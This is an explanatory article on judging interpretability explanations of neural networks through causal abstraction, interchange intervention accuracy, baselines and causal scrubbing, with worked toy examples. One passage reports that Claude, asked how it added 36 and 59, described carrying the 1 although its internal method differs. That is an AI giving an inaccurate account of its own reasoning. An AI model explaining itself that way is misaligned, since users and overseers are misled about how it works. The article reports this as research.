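# Can a faithfulness score justify calling a simplified algorithm an explanation of a neural network?

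## What does it mean for an algorithm to explain a neural network?

A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output by passing numbers through layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results and puts the sum through a simple function. An automatic training procedure, rather than an engineer, sets the weights by adjusting them over many examples until the outputs are good enough, and they are then fixed. As a result, nobody writes down the method that the finished network uses. Researchers in the field of mechanistic interpretability try to work it out afterwards.

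Researchers often propose a short, readable algorithm as the explanation of what a neural network does, and support it with a score between 0 and 1 for how well the two agree. To evaluate this score, we first need to know what it is supposed to measure, which means knowing what would have to be true of the network for the algorithm to be a correct account of it. We call the network the *low-level model* and the simplified algorithm proposed as its explanation the *high-level model*.

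### Why the weights are not enough, and why behaviour is not enough either

Anyone who has a neural network's weights can trace every multiplication from input to output and rerun the computation with any number changed. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, concede that the low-level causal facts are therefore already known. But people cannot do much with these facts. A blog post from the Stanford AI Lab lists questions that users want answered, such as whether a model handles a certain kind of input, whether it treats all groups fairly, and whether it is safe to deploy. A record of several billion multiplications doesn't answer them. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, use the term "interpretability gap" for the difference between what models can do and what people understand about how they do it, and warn that the gap may widen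 as models grow.

Checking that an algorithm gives the same answers as a network is not enough to show that it explains the network, because many different methods give the same answers. To add 36 and 59, a program could look the sum up in a memorised table, or it could carry the 1, as children learn to do at school. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a different method in the company's language model Claude: one path estimates the rough size of the sum, a parallel path works out the last digit, and the two combine to give 95. Kantamneni and Tegmark's *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* proposes that three mid-sized language models use yet another method, the "Clock" algorithm, in which they represent numbers as points on a helix and add by manipulating the helices. All these methods give the same output whenever they get the sum right,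 so a list of correct sums can't show which one a network uses.

The usual terms come from the vision scientist David Marr, who in 1982 distinguished three ways to describe a system: by the function it computes, by the algorithm it uses to compute that function, or by the hardware that runs the algorithm. The explanations discussed here are at the level of the algorithm, and evidence for them has to come from inside the network.

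### A network small enough to check by hand

Getting that evidence requires interfering with the network and observing the effects. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, set out what counts as success by treating both the network and the algorithm as *causal models*. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that determines its value from the values of other variables. Running the model means setting the inputs and then applying the rules in order. An *intervention* sets a variable to a chosen value, overriding its rule, while the variables that depend on it still follow their own rules. In an algorithm, the variables are the inputs, the intermediate results and the output. In a network, they are the activations, which are the numbers that the neurons output.

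The running example is a task that psychologists have used to test abstract thought in infants and animals. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to decide whether the same relation holds in each, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. The answer is yes for two diamonds beside two smiling faces, because both pairs match, and also for a diamond and a circle beside a smiling face and a frowning one, because neither pair does. Chimpanzees can learn this task, but pigeons have not yet shown that they can.

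The obvious algorithm has seven variables. The four inputs, A₁ to A₄, are each 0 or 1. B₁ is 1 if A₁ equals A₂ and 0 otherwise, and B₂ does the same for A₃ and A₄. The output C is 1 ("yes") if B₁ equals B₂ and 0 ("no") otherwise.

The network has thirteen variables: four inputs X₁ to X₄, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output Y. Each neuron applies a function with the name ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with 0. Geiger, Harding and Icard chose the weights by hand. The first hidden layer computes differences within each pair:

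H₁ = ReLU(X₁ − X₂), H₂ = ReLU(X₂ − X₁), H₃ = ReLU(X₃ − X₄), H₄ = ReLU(X₄ − X₃)

At most one of H₁ and H₂ can be above zero, so their sum is just the size of the difference between X₁ and X₂. Write p for that sum: with inputs of 0 and 1, p is 0 if the first pair matches and 1 if it does not. Write q for the corresponding sum H₃ + H₄. The second hidden layer then computes ReLU(p − q), ReLU(q − p), p and q, and the output neuron combines them with weights 1, 1, −0.99 and −0.99:

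Y = ReLU(|p − q| − 0.99p − 0.99q)

There are only four cases to check.

| First pair | Second pair | p | q | Sum before the last ReLU | Y | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| equal | equal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| unequal | equal | 1 | 0 | 1 − 0.99 = 0.01 | 0.01 | no |
| equal | unequal | 0 | 1 | 1 − 0.99 = 0.01 | 0.01 | no |
| unequal | unequal | 1 | 1 | 0 − 1.98 = −1.98 | 0 | yes |

If an output of zero counts as "yes" and anything above zero as "no", the network is always right. The minus signs are essential because with +0.99 in their place, two unequal pairs would give Y = 1.98 and the network would get that case wrong. The value 0.99 matters too, since a weight of exactly −1 would make Y zero in all four rows.

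### Matching the two up

So far, we have only shown that the network and the algorithm agree in behaviour. To compare their insides, we need an *alignment map*, a rule that specifies which part of the network's activity stands for which variable of the algorithm. (This is unrelated to aligning AI with human values.) Here each Aᵢ corresponds to Xᵢ, and C corresponds to Y, on the reading just given. B₁ corresponds to the two neurons H₁ and H₂ together. The map sets B₁ to 1 when they are equal, which on real inputs happens only when both are zero. B₂ corresponds to H₃ and H₄ in the same way. The map drops the second hidden layer, which has no counterpart in the algorithm.

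The test is an *interchange intervention*, which gives a variable the value it would have had on a different input. For example, in the base input 1, 1, 0, 0, both pairs are equal, so the answer is yes. In the source input 1, 0, 0, 1, neither pair is equal, so the answer is also yes. The intervention runs the base input but gives B₁ the value it has on the source input.

In the algorithm, B₁ is 0 on the source input and B₂ is 1 on the base input. They differ, so C = 0 and the answer changes to no, although each input alone gives yes.

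In the network, the first hidden layer is (0, 0, 0, 0) on the base and (1, 0, 0, 1) on the source. The alignment map identifies B₁ with the first two neurons, so we copy only those two values from the source into the base, giving (1, 0, 0, 0). Then p = 1 and q = 0, the second hidden layer becomes (1, 0, 1, 0), and Y = 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, so the network's output flips to "no", as the algorithm's did. Neither input produces a "no" without the intervention, so this match can't come from the network copying its answer to one of them.

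*Exact abstraction* is the relation that holds when this works every time. Geiger, Harding and Icard state it as an equation, which in slightly simplified notation is:

τ(Run(network, i)) = Run(algorithm, ω(i))

Here i is an intervention on the network and ω(i) is the matching intervention on the algorithm. Run gives the complete state that a model ends up in, and τ translates a state of the network into a state of the algorithm. The equation means that intervening on the network and translating the resulting state gives the same result as translating the intervention and running it on the algorithm. This has to hold for every intervention that has a translation, and for intermediate variables as well as the output. In the example, the altered network's state translates to B₁ = 0, B₂ = 1, C = 0 with the base inputs unchanged, which is the state of the altered algorithm.

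One successful interchange is little evidence that the rest will succeed. With 16 possible inputs, there are 256 ways to pair a base with a source for B₁, another 256 for B₂, and 4,096 ways to change both at once from separate sources. We don't need to check each one, because everything after the first hidden layer depends only on the sums H₁ + H₂ and H₃ + H₄, and values from a real input always make each sum 0 or 1. Every interchange therefore matches one of the four rows of the table, where the network and algorithm agree.

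The phrase "from a real input" matters because the algorithm and the network can disagree when internal values are set to ones that no input produces. Suppose someone forces H₁ and H₂ both to 2, which no input of 0s and 1s can bring about, while the second pair is equal. The two neurons are equal, so a careless reading of the map gives B₁ = 1 and a final answer of yes. But p is now 4, so Y is 4 − 3.96 = 0.04 and the network outputs no. When Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues build a map for interchange interventions, they leave it undefined for internal values that no input produces. Exact abstraction in this form therefore covers only the states that the network can reach by processing inputs or by mixing the results of several inputs.

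What the test adds to a comparison of behaviour shows up best with a circuit that fails it. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe one that solves the same task in a different way. A variable D₁ compares the first pair, but nothing further along uses the result. A second variable, D₂, computes the final answer from all four inputs in a single step, and the output copies D₂. On every input this circuit and the algorithm agree. Now let D₁ stand for B₁ and repeat the interchange from above. D₁ changes to 0, nothing else changes, and the output stays at yes where the algorithm has switched to no. (The failure is relative to that alignment map. A more convoluted map, which recodes the variables, lets even this circuit pass, and whether anyone should accept such maps is a serious problem for the whole approach.)

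In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) ran experiments of this kind on a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. When given a sentence to complete about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model outputs "Austin". They hypothesised that it uses a two-step algorithm, which finds the state and then the state's capital. To test this, they suppressed a group of internal features (patterns of activity that seem to stand for a concept) for Texas and switched on the features for California that they had found with a similar sentence about Oakland. The model then output "Sacramento". This test is looser than the textbook interchange because the experimenters also choose how strongly to inject the new features, and some swaps needed stronger injection than others. Still, it is hard to see why the answer would change to the capital of California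 if the model had merely memorised the pairing of Dallas with Austin.

### Faithful explanations and convincing ones

Explanations need to be tested because people can't tell whether one is correct by reading it. In the standard account of why, *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) separate two properties that earlier work had often conflated. *Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation represents the process that produces the model's behaviour, and *plausibility* is how convincing the explanation is to humans. They give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation of the prediction. If the explanation is persuasive but wrong, the judge is probably worse off than with no explanation.

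Jacovi and Goldberg advised keeping human opinions of an explanation's quality out of any test of faithfulness. A person who could tell whether the explanation matched the model's workings would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. Checking whether people work better with the explanations than without them doesn't test faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that claims to highlight the important words in a text, but highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. Users soon learn to distrust answers that come with highlighted punctuation, and their performance improves even though the highlights have no connection to how the model reached its decision.

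Plausible explanations can also be faithful. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, a 2024 study of explanations that language models write for their own answers, found a positive correlation between plausibility, as scored by the model GPT-4o, and a causal measure of faithfulness, though the sample was small. But an explanation can be plausible without being faithful, as in the arithmetic example from 2025. When a user asks Claude how it got 95 from 36 + 59, it describes the school method of carrying the 1. This is a sensible explanation of how to add, but according to Anthropic, the model adds differently. The company suggests that the model learned to explain sums from text that people wrote, but had to develop its own way of doing them.

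The pair-equality circuits are also a counterexample to an assumption behind one popular way of measuring faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg found that a family of tests relied on the assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. If that were true, any explanation that reproduces the model's decisions would be faithful. But the algorithm and the circuit with the idle variable D₁ make identical predictions on all 16 inputs and compute them differently, so the assumption is false even for toy models. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a 2026 doctoral thesis, still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, because researchers assess it through proxy measures that rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions.

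Interchange interventions are attractive because they limit how much the result depends on anyone's sense of a good explanation. People propose the algorithm and the alignment map, and their taste certainly affects those choices. But once both are fixed, the result depends only on whether the network does what the algorithm does under intervention.

### The trouble with exactness

The hand-built network passes because its designers built it to pass. Networks that come out of training are much less obliging.

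The first difficulty is finding the algorithm's variables in the network. Geiger, Harding and Icard report that, in earlier work on a network trained on the pair-equality task, Geiger and others could not find any set of hidden-layer neurons that corresponded to B₁ or B₂. Training tends to spread each piece of information over many neurons and to store several pieces in the same ones. In a toy case from Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, two inputs x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, feed two neurons that hold a copy of them rotated by 20 degrees, so that the first neuron is about 0.94x₁ + 0.34x₂ and the second is about −0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂. Together the neurons keep all the information, but neither represents a single input, so an interchange on one neuron disturbs both quantities. Rotating the coordinates back by 20 degrees makes each axis hold exactly one input again. The simple algorithm likewise fitted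 the trained pair-equality network once the experimenters had found the right rotation.

The second difficulty is that an algorithm seldom fits a network completely, and better coordinates don't always fix this. The Stanford AI Lab post mentions networks from 2022 that had perfect accuracy on their task but departed from the proposed algorithm under some interchange interventions. Lindsey and colleagues found that, in a large language model, the two-step route from Dallas through Texas to Austin coexists with a shortcut that bypasses Texas, so the two-step algorithm leaves out part of what produces the answer. They got satisfying insight from their method for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they say that even the successes capture a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

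Jacovi and Goldberg argued that an explanation is an approximation and loses information, so it must depart from the model's real reasoning on some inputs. They called strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn". Their conclusion does not follow, because an explanation can leave things out without getting anything wrong. The pair-equality algorithm, for example, omits an entire layer of its network and reduces pairs of numbers to a single yes or no, yet it is right about every interchange intervention. Their claim has still held up rather well as a prediction about the networks people actually train.

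One could try to make the algorithm match the network exactly by adding exceptions to it. Geiger, Harding and Icard consider a network that behaves just like the pair-equality algorithm except that it treats one particular unequal pair as equal. Strictly speaking, the network implements a different algorithm that includes this exception. One exception is tolerable, but a language model could easily require so many that the "simplified" algorithm would be as hard to read as the weights.

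Almost no algorithm satisfies the strict relation without patches. A single mismatch among thousands of interventions breaks it, so an algorithm that fails once in ten thousand trials is ruled out along with one that fails half the time. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues call exact abstraction "all-or-nothing" for this reason, and say that practice needs a graded notion. They propose *approximate abstraction*, which measures how closely the effects of matched interventions agree, for instance by the share of interchange interventions after which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

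## How is partial agreement turned into a score?

Nearly every algorithm that researchers propose for a trained network fails the test of exact abstraction, so the test is little help in telling good algorithms from bad ones. Jacovi and Goldberg made a similar complaint in 2020 about research on explaining language-processing networks. In the pattern they described, someone proposes an explanation method, and someone else constructs a case where it goes wrong and declares it unfaithful. One such case is enough to refute a method, but confirming that it is faithful could require checking every possible input. They expected every method to fail by this standard and thought further refutations would be unproductive.

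### The case for degrees

Their reason was that an explanation loses information and so must go wrong somewhere. They inferred the error from the loss using the *pigeonhole principle*, which states that if there are more pigeons than holes, at least two pigeons share a hole. Here the pigeons are presumably the many ways a network can process an input, and the holes are the fewer ways an explanation can distinguish, so at least two different processes must share one description.

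Two network states can share a description without error if the description is true of both. In the hand-built pair-equality network, the first two neurons are at (1, 0) for one unequal pair and at (0, 1) for the other. Both states translate to "the first pair is unequal", which is correct in both cases. To show that losing information leads to error, the pigeonhole argument must also assume that the details an explanation drops affect something it does mention. Whether they do varies from network to network, so it takes experiments to find out.

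Their practical argument doesn't depend on the pigeonhole argument, since anyone choosing between two imperfect explanations needs to know which is better. Jacovi and Goldberg asked for a definition that would let researchers say when a method is "sufficiently faithful to be useful in practice", and left the field to work out the mathematics. They suggested two ways faithfulness could vary. A method might be faithful enough for some models and tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive, but not for others, such as answering questions. Or it might be faithful in some regions of the input space, perhaps only on single inputs. Deciding whether a method is sufficiently faithful still requires a yes or no, so a scale alone isn't enough and somebody has to choose a threshold on it.

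Beckers and Halpern, who worked out much of the theory of exact abstraction in *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018), also wanted a graded version because the mappings between levels are only approximately correct in most real-life settings.

### Three choices and a cut-off

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues give the most flexible definition in the 2025 journal version of their paper, *Causal Abstraction for Mechanistic Interpretability*. It keeps the two sides of the equation for exact abstraction, which are the network's translated state and the algorithm's state after matching interventions. Instead of requiring them to be identical every time, it measures how similar they are and sums up the results:

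score = S[ Sim( τ(Run(network, i)), Run(algorithm, ω(i)) ) ], with i drawn at random from P

Whoever uses the formula has to fill in three parts of it:

- **Sim**, the similarity measure, takes the two states and gives a number. It might be 1 if they are identical and 0 otherwise, or it might be the size of the difference between two of their values.
- **P** is a probability distribution over interventions. It determines how often each one comes up in the test.
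- **S** is a statistic that reduces all the results to a single number, such as their mean.

Judging the algorithm by its score requires a cut-off, written η. If the score is above η, the algorithm counts as an "η-approximate abstraction" of the network. The mathematics doesn't determine η, and people disagree about who should set it.

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues also allow Sim to be a distance, and in their worked example a larger number means a worse match. Read literally, the definition would then accept an algorithm because it matches the network poorly. When Sim is a distance, the cut-off has to be a maximum.

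They left the choices open on purpose, because they think the right measure depends on the situation. For safety reasons, some kinds of input might require a perfectly faithful account of the network, while for others perfect faithfulness matters less. The formula also covers several familiar measures, including the differences in output probability that researchers often use to score circuits. Using one formula makes scores easier to compare, provided that people report their choices along with the score. The next example shows how much a score can depend on those choices.

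### One algorithm, several scores

In the paper's worked example, the low-level model adds two whole numbers correctly. The high-level model, which uses only multiples of ten, rounds each number down and adds the results. To compare the two, τ rounds the true sum down as well. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues set no upper limit on the numbers and make them all equally likely, which is strictly impossible for an infinite set. Using only the numbers from 0 to 99 avoids the problem and gives the same result.

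For 34 + 52, the true sum is 86, which τ rounds down to 80. The algorithm also gets 80, from 30 + 50, so the two agree. For 36 + 59, the true sum is 95, which τ rounds down to 90, but the algorithm gets 80 again. It drops the last digits, 6 and 9, and so misses the 1 they carry into the tens.

In general, the two models agree if the last digits add up to 9 or less, and the algorithm is exactly 10 short if they add up to 10 or more. If the first number ends in 1, the second must end in 9 to produce a carry. If the first ends in 2, the second must end in 8 or 9, and so on, so 1 + 2 + … + 9 = 45 of the 100 equally likely pairs of last digits produce a carry. The models therefore agree in 55% of cases, the mean error is 0.45 × 10 = 4.5, and the worst error is 10.

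These figures describe the same pair of models but leave very different impressions. The mean of the true sums is 99, so an error of 4.5 is about 4.5% of a typical answer. One could fairly call the algorithm 95% accurate, or equally fairly report that it gets the answer right 55% of the time. With a cut-off of 0.9, it passes on the first measure and fails on the second. The mean error is probably the right measure for estimating a shopping bill, but not for checking somebody's arithmetic. The worst error, 10, can also be more serious than it sounds, since the algorithm outputs 0 for 5 + 5.

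The choice of test cases can change the result even more than the choice of measure.

| Numbers in the test | Share of cases that agree | Mean error | Worst error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All from 0 to 99 | 55% | 4.5 | 10 |
| Only those ending in 0 to 4 | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Only those ending in 5 to 9 | 0% | 10 | 10 |

Neither model changes between the rows. A researcher who happened to test only numbers ending in 0 to 4 would report a perfect score in good faith.

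The score also depends on the alignment map τ. If τ didn't round the true sum, the two models would agree in 1% of cases (when both numbers end in 0), and the mean error would double to 9.

### The average and the worst case

Among these choices, theorists have disagreed most about the statistic. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern began with the worst case in *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019). Their running example is the climate pattern El Niño. The low-level model has variables for wind speed and sea temperature at each point on a grid across the equatorial Pacific, and the high-level model has one variable for wind and one for temperature. Earlier researchers had learned such a high-level model from data, and its predictions of the wind's effect were informative but imperfect.

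Beckers and colleagues measure the imperfection as the largest distance between the translated result of an intervention on the low-level model and the high-level model's prediction, across every allowed intervention and background condition. If this distance is no more than α, the high-level model is an α-approximate abstraction, and no prediction covered by the definition is off by more than α. They also show that α can be 0 only if the abstraction is exact. A mean error of 0 is weaker because it shows agreement only on interventions that have some chance of appearing in the test, as the second row of the table illustrates.

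Because the guarantee is based on the worst case, a single unusual case determines the whole score, however well the algorithm does elsewhere. If the similarity measure registers only match or mismatch, as it must when the output is a plain yes or no, one mismatch produces the worst possible value, and the graded notion of abstraction becomes the exact one.

Beckers and colleagues note that an abstraction is often meant to exclude rare low-level boundary cases. For example, someone who sets a room to 70°F doesn't consider the possibility that the heater will superheat one corner and freeze the rest so that the average comes out right. They therefore define a second distance that averages over background conditions and over the ways of carrying out each high-level intervention, weighting each way by how likely it is. This distance still takes the worst case over the high-level interventions.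 For people who worry only about serious mistakes, they also propose measuring the probability of an error of at least some size β. For the rounding algorithm over all numbers from 0 to 99, this probability is 45% for errors of 10 or more and zero for errors of 11 or more.

One of their theorems applies when the alignment map gives each high-level variable its own separate group of low-level variables. In that case, for any approximate abstraction, there is another low-level model, with the same variables but different rules, of which the algorithm is an *exact* abstraction. This holds however large α is, so even a very inaccurate algorithm is a fully correct account of some other network. The theorem doesn't limit how far that network can be from the real one, and this distance is what matters.

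Researchers haven't settled on one statistic since. Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, list one earlier proposal that takes the worst case and two that take the average. For neural networks, the average has the practical advantage that people can estimate it. Nobody can run every intervention on a large network, so researchers draw a random sample, whose mean is a fair estimate of the true mean. A cautious user would want to know the worst case, but sampling alone can't establish it. The largest error in a sample shows only that the worst case is at least that bad. If one intervention in a thousand fails, a random sample of 100 will contain no failures about nine times out of ten.

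### Interchange intervention accuracy

The usual score for neural networks is *interchange intervention accuracy*, or IIA, which Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) still describes it as the typical way to evaluate a causal abstraction. IIA is the share of interchange interventions after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. To get it from the general formula, let Sim be 1 if the two outputs match and 0 if they don't. Let P cover only interchange interventions, with every pair of a base and a source input equally likely. Let S be the mean, which for ones and zeros is the share of ones.

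Ordinary accuracy is a special case of IIA. If the source and base are the same input, the intervention replaces a value with itself. Restricting P to such pairs therefore reduces IIA to the share of inputs on which the network and the algorithm agree without intervention. This is the same comparison of behaviour that failed to distinguish the pair-equality algorithm from the circuit with the idle variable D₁.

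Some of that weakness remains in the full score. If D₁ stands for B₁ again and we run all 256 interchanges, the circuit's output never changes, because nothing in the circuit depends on D₁. But in half of the pairs, the source and the base have the same value of B₁, so the algorithm's output doesn't change either, and the test counts a match. D₁ therefore gets an IIA of 50%, even though it has no effect on the output.

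IIA also compares only outputs. Beckers and colleagues let researchers give a weight of zero to any variable they don't care about, and IIA in effect gives that weight to every intermediate variable. Méloux and colleagues therefore object that even a perfect IIA does not certify an abstraction, because the intermediate variables may still disagree. Suppose, for example, that all variables are 0 or 1, and that in the algorithm U copies the input X, V copies U, and the output copies V. In the network, U and V both copy X directly, and the output is 1 if an odd number of X, U and V are 1. If a new value is swapped into either U or V alone, both the network and the algorithm output that value, so IIA over single swaps is 100%. But changing U in the network leaves V unchanged, whereas in the algorithm V copies U. Swapping both at once would expose the difference in the outputs, so the problem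 is partly the choice of P.

The same researchers object that most versions of approximate abstraction never test the parts of the network that the alignment map leaves out. Calling those parts irrelevant is a strong claim about the network, and a score that doesn't test them can't support it. The researchers' own measure, the *Causal Abstraction Error*, includes interventions on those parts.

### Right on every input, with a score of 81.25%

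Geiger, Wu and colleagues illustrate IIA with a network small enough to work through completely. Its task is to output "yes" if both of its inputs are 1 and "no" otherwise. The algorithm has two intermediate variables, V₁ and V₂, which copy the two inputs, and it answers yes if both are 1. The network has two hidden neurons, which the alignment map pairs with V₁ and V₂:

H₁ = 0.45X₁ + 0.05X₂, H₂ = 0.05X₁ + 0.5X₂

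The network answers yes if H₁ + H₂ is greater than 1.

| X₁, X₂ | H₁ | H₂ | Sum | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 1, 0 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 | no |
| 0, 1 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.55 | no |
| 1, 1 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 1.05 | yes |

All four answers are right. With 0, 1 as the base and 1, 0 as the source, we can then test V₁ by swapping in the source's value. In the algorithm, V₁ becomes 1 and V₂ is already 1, so the answer is yes. In the network, H₁ becomes 0.45 and H₂ stays at 0.50. The sum is 0.95, and the answer is no.

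However, each neuron also carries a little of the other input. When both inputs are 1, these traces of 0.05 help push the sum over the threshold of 1, and an interchange can remove one or both of them. There are 16 ordered pairs of base and source. For V₁, the algorithm outputs yes in four of them, where the network's sums are 0.95, 1.00, 1.00 and 1.05. Only the last exceeds 1, so three interchanges fail. In the other twelve pairs, the algorithm and the network both output no. The count for V₂ is the same, so 6 of the 32 interchanges fail and the IIA is 26/32, or 81.25%.

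This score is less impressive than it sounds, because a network that always answers no would match the algorithm in 24 of the 32 cases and score 75%. The network that solves the task perfectly gets two more matches, but both come from swaps in which the base and the source are the same input, 1, 1, so the swap changes nothing. If we exclude all eight swaps between identical inputs, both networks match the algorithm in 18 of the remaining 24 cases, so the network that solves the task perfectly does no better than the one that ignores its input.

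The score also depends on conventions for handling ties and counting passes. Four of the six failures are exact ties at the threshold. If the network output yes at a sum of exactly 1, its behavior on all four inputs would stay the same, but its IIA would rise to 30/32, or 93.75%. *Bucketing the Good Apples* uses a stricter count, in which a pair of inputs passes only if the swap works for every variable of the algorithm. The six failures fall on six different pairs, so the original network would pass 10 of 16 and score 62.5%.

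The network fails narrowly, since a sum of 0.95 is close to 1. A similarity measure that compared the sums with the threshold would record a near miss, whereas IIA records a failure. A theorem in *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026), a paper on making networks smaller by replacing parts of them, relates the two ways of scoring. A network typically gives each possible answer a number, its *logit*, and outputs the answer with the highest one. Suppose that after an intervention no logit differs between the two models by more than ε. The highest logit can then be lower by at most ε and any other can be higher by at most ε, so the answer stays the same if the lead was more than 2ε. The share of mismatched answers is therefore at most the share of cases in which the lead is 2ε or less, plus the share in which some logit differs by more than ε. If those shares are 3% and 2%, IIA is at least 95%.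 So small numerical differences cause wrong answers only where the decision was already close, as it is in this network.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues built the example to introduce a training method. The method carries out an interchange on the network, treats the algorithm's answer as correct and adjusts the weights accordingly. One adjustment raises the weight of 0.45 to about 0.50 and the weight of 0.5 to about 0.55, and slightly changes the threshold and the output weights. All 32 interchanges then succeed, and the network's answers to the four inputs don't change.

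They write that an IIA of 1 makes the algorithm an explanation of how the network behaves, and that below 1, a higher score gives us more "license" to reason about the algorithm in place of the network. Their own example is a problem for the second claim, because at 81.25%, anyone who used the algorithm to predict which swaps between different inputs would produce a yes would have been wrong about every one.

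## What does a particular score tell us?

The 81.25% in the last example was hard to judge until we knew that a network ignoring its input would score 75%. We need a comparison like this to interpret any faithfulness score.

### The score for doing nothing

Suppose a network and an algorithm give the same answers on ordinary inputs, and we run 100 interchange interventions on both. In 70 of them, the algorithm's answer doesn't change, because the swapped values are equal or their difference doesn't affect the answer. Intervening on an idle part of the network, like D₁ in the earlier circuit, never changes the network's answer, so that part matches the algorithm in exactly those 70 cases and scores 70%.

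Now suppose a different part scores 90% on the 100 swaps. If it matches in all 70 swaps where the answer should stay the same, it matches in only 20 of the 30 where the answer should change, or 67%. It could also have matched in 60 of the 70 and all of the 30. A score of 90% is therefore compatible with anything from 67% to 100% on the 30 swaps that an idle part would fail, which are the ones that really test the claim.

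One remedy is to subtract the baseline, which is the score for doing nothing, and stretch what is left back to a scale that ends at 1:

adjusted score = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

The 90% becomes 0.2/0.3, or 67%, and the 81.25% becomes 0.0625/0.25, or 25%. It is even more informative to report separate scores for cases where the answer should change and cases where it shouldn't. In the last example, the answer should change in eight of the 32 swaps, and the network gets four of those eight right. All four change a yes to a no, which is easy when the network's sum only just passes the threshold.

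Baselines matter just as much for circuits. A circuit is a subset of a network's components that somebody claims produces a given behaviour, and researchers score it by removing everything else and measuring how well the remainder performs. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses a formula with the baseline built in:

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(network) − m(nothing))

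Here m is any measure of performance, and m(nothing) is the performance left when the circuit is removed too. Suppose the task is to choose between two names, and the full network is right 95% of the time, the circuit 86% and random guessing 50%. Dividing 86 by 95 gives 91%, but the formula subtracts 50 from both numbers first, which gives 36/45, or 80%.

### Mild swaps and severe ones

The experimenter's choice of swaps determines how many of them should change the answer. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) measured how much this choice can change a score. The low-level model was a network that recognises handwritten digits with over 98% accuracy. The high-level models were smaller versions of it, with 256 neurons instead of 512 in the second hidden layer, so they were simpler than the original but still hard to read as algorithms. Each test took two images and went through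 the 256 values from one of them, one at a time, giving each a probability p of being replaced by the corresponding value from the other. The score was the share of tests in which both models then gave the same digit.

| How the smaller network was made | Score at p = 0.5 | Score at p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Merging neurons | 55.9% | 98.4% |
| Dropping the neurons whose activity varies least | 68.9% | 99.0% |
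| Dropping neurons at random | 52.1% | 95.4% |

A test replaces about 128 values at p = 0.5 and about 26 at p = 0.1. The same three models appear in both columns. With a cut-off of 0.9, they all pass at p = 0.1 and all fail at p = 0.5. Even dropping half the neurons at random gives over 95% at p = 0.1. The baseline is a likely reason, since changing a tenth of the values presumably leaves the digit unchanged in most tests.

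Severe swaps aren't necessarily the right test, though. A state that mixes half of a 3 with half of a 7 resembles nothing the network computes from a real image, so a mismatch there may not matter to someone who only cares about real images. Asiaee recommends reporting results at several severities. The choice of similarity measure also mattered more when the swaps were severe. For p up to 0.2, three measures gave scores between 0.94 and 0.99, too close to tell apart with the available data. At p = 0.5, counting matching digits gave 0.674, while comparing the models' output probabilities gave 0.578.

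### Causal scrubbing

Interchange interventions change a variable and check for the effect the hypothesis predicts. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) instead makes every change that should have *no* effect if the hypothesis is true, all at once, and checks whether the network still performs as well.

The post's example is a network whose input is three numbers. According to the hypothesis, part A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, part B does the same for the second, and part D combines them into "at least one is". The third number and a further part, C, are irrelevant. The procedure starts at the output and works back:

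1. Pick a reference input at random, say (5, 6, 7). D should be "yes".
2. Pick another input at random for which D should also be "yes", say (8, 0, 4). For this one, A should be "yes" and B "no".
3. Pick a fresh input for each of A and B that agrees on its value, say (9, 1, 2) for A, because 9 is greater than 3, and (2, 3, 8) for B, because 3 is not.
4. Fill in whatever the hypothesis treats as irrelevant, such as C, with its activity on a random input.
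5. Let the network finish its computation from these pieces, and record its loss, a number that is higher the worse the output.
6. Repeat many times and take the mean.

If the hypothesis is right, the network has kept all the information it needs, although its activity now comes from several unrelated inputs. If the network also depends on something that the hypothesis leaves out, the procedure scrambles it and the loss should rise. Redwood Research turns the result into a percentage with two reference points, the loss of the intact network and the loss when the correct labels are shuffled at random:

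loss recovered = (scrubbed loss − shuffled loss) / (intact loss − shuffled loss) × 100%

If the intact loss is 1, the shuffled loss 5 and the scrubbed loss 2, the hypothesis recovers 3/4 of the loss, or 75%.

One network that Redwood Research tested decides whether a string of brackets is balanced. The hypothesis about how it does this had three parts. The first named three attention heads (components that move information between positions in a text) and the check each performs, such as whether there are as many opening brackets as closing ones. The second and third specified how the heads get the information for those checks. The first and second parts together scored 88%, the first and third 84%, and all three 72%.

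The fall from 88% to 72% doesn't make the fuller hypothesis a worse account of the network, because a more detailed hypothesis permits more swaps, any of which could lower the score. The hypothesis that the network somehow works out the answer from its input permits no swaps, so it recovers 100% of the loss even though it explains nothing. The percentage of loss recovered is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how detailed the hypothesis is.

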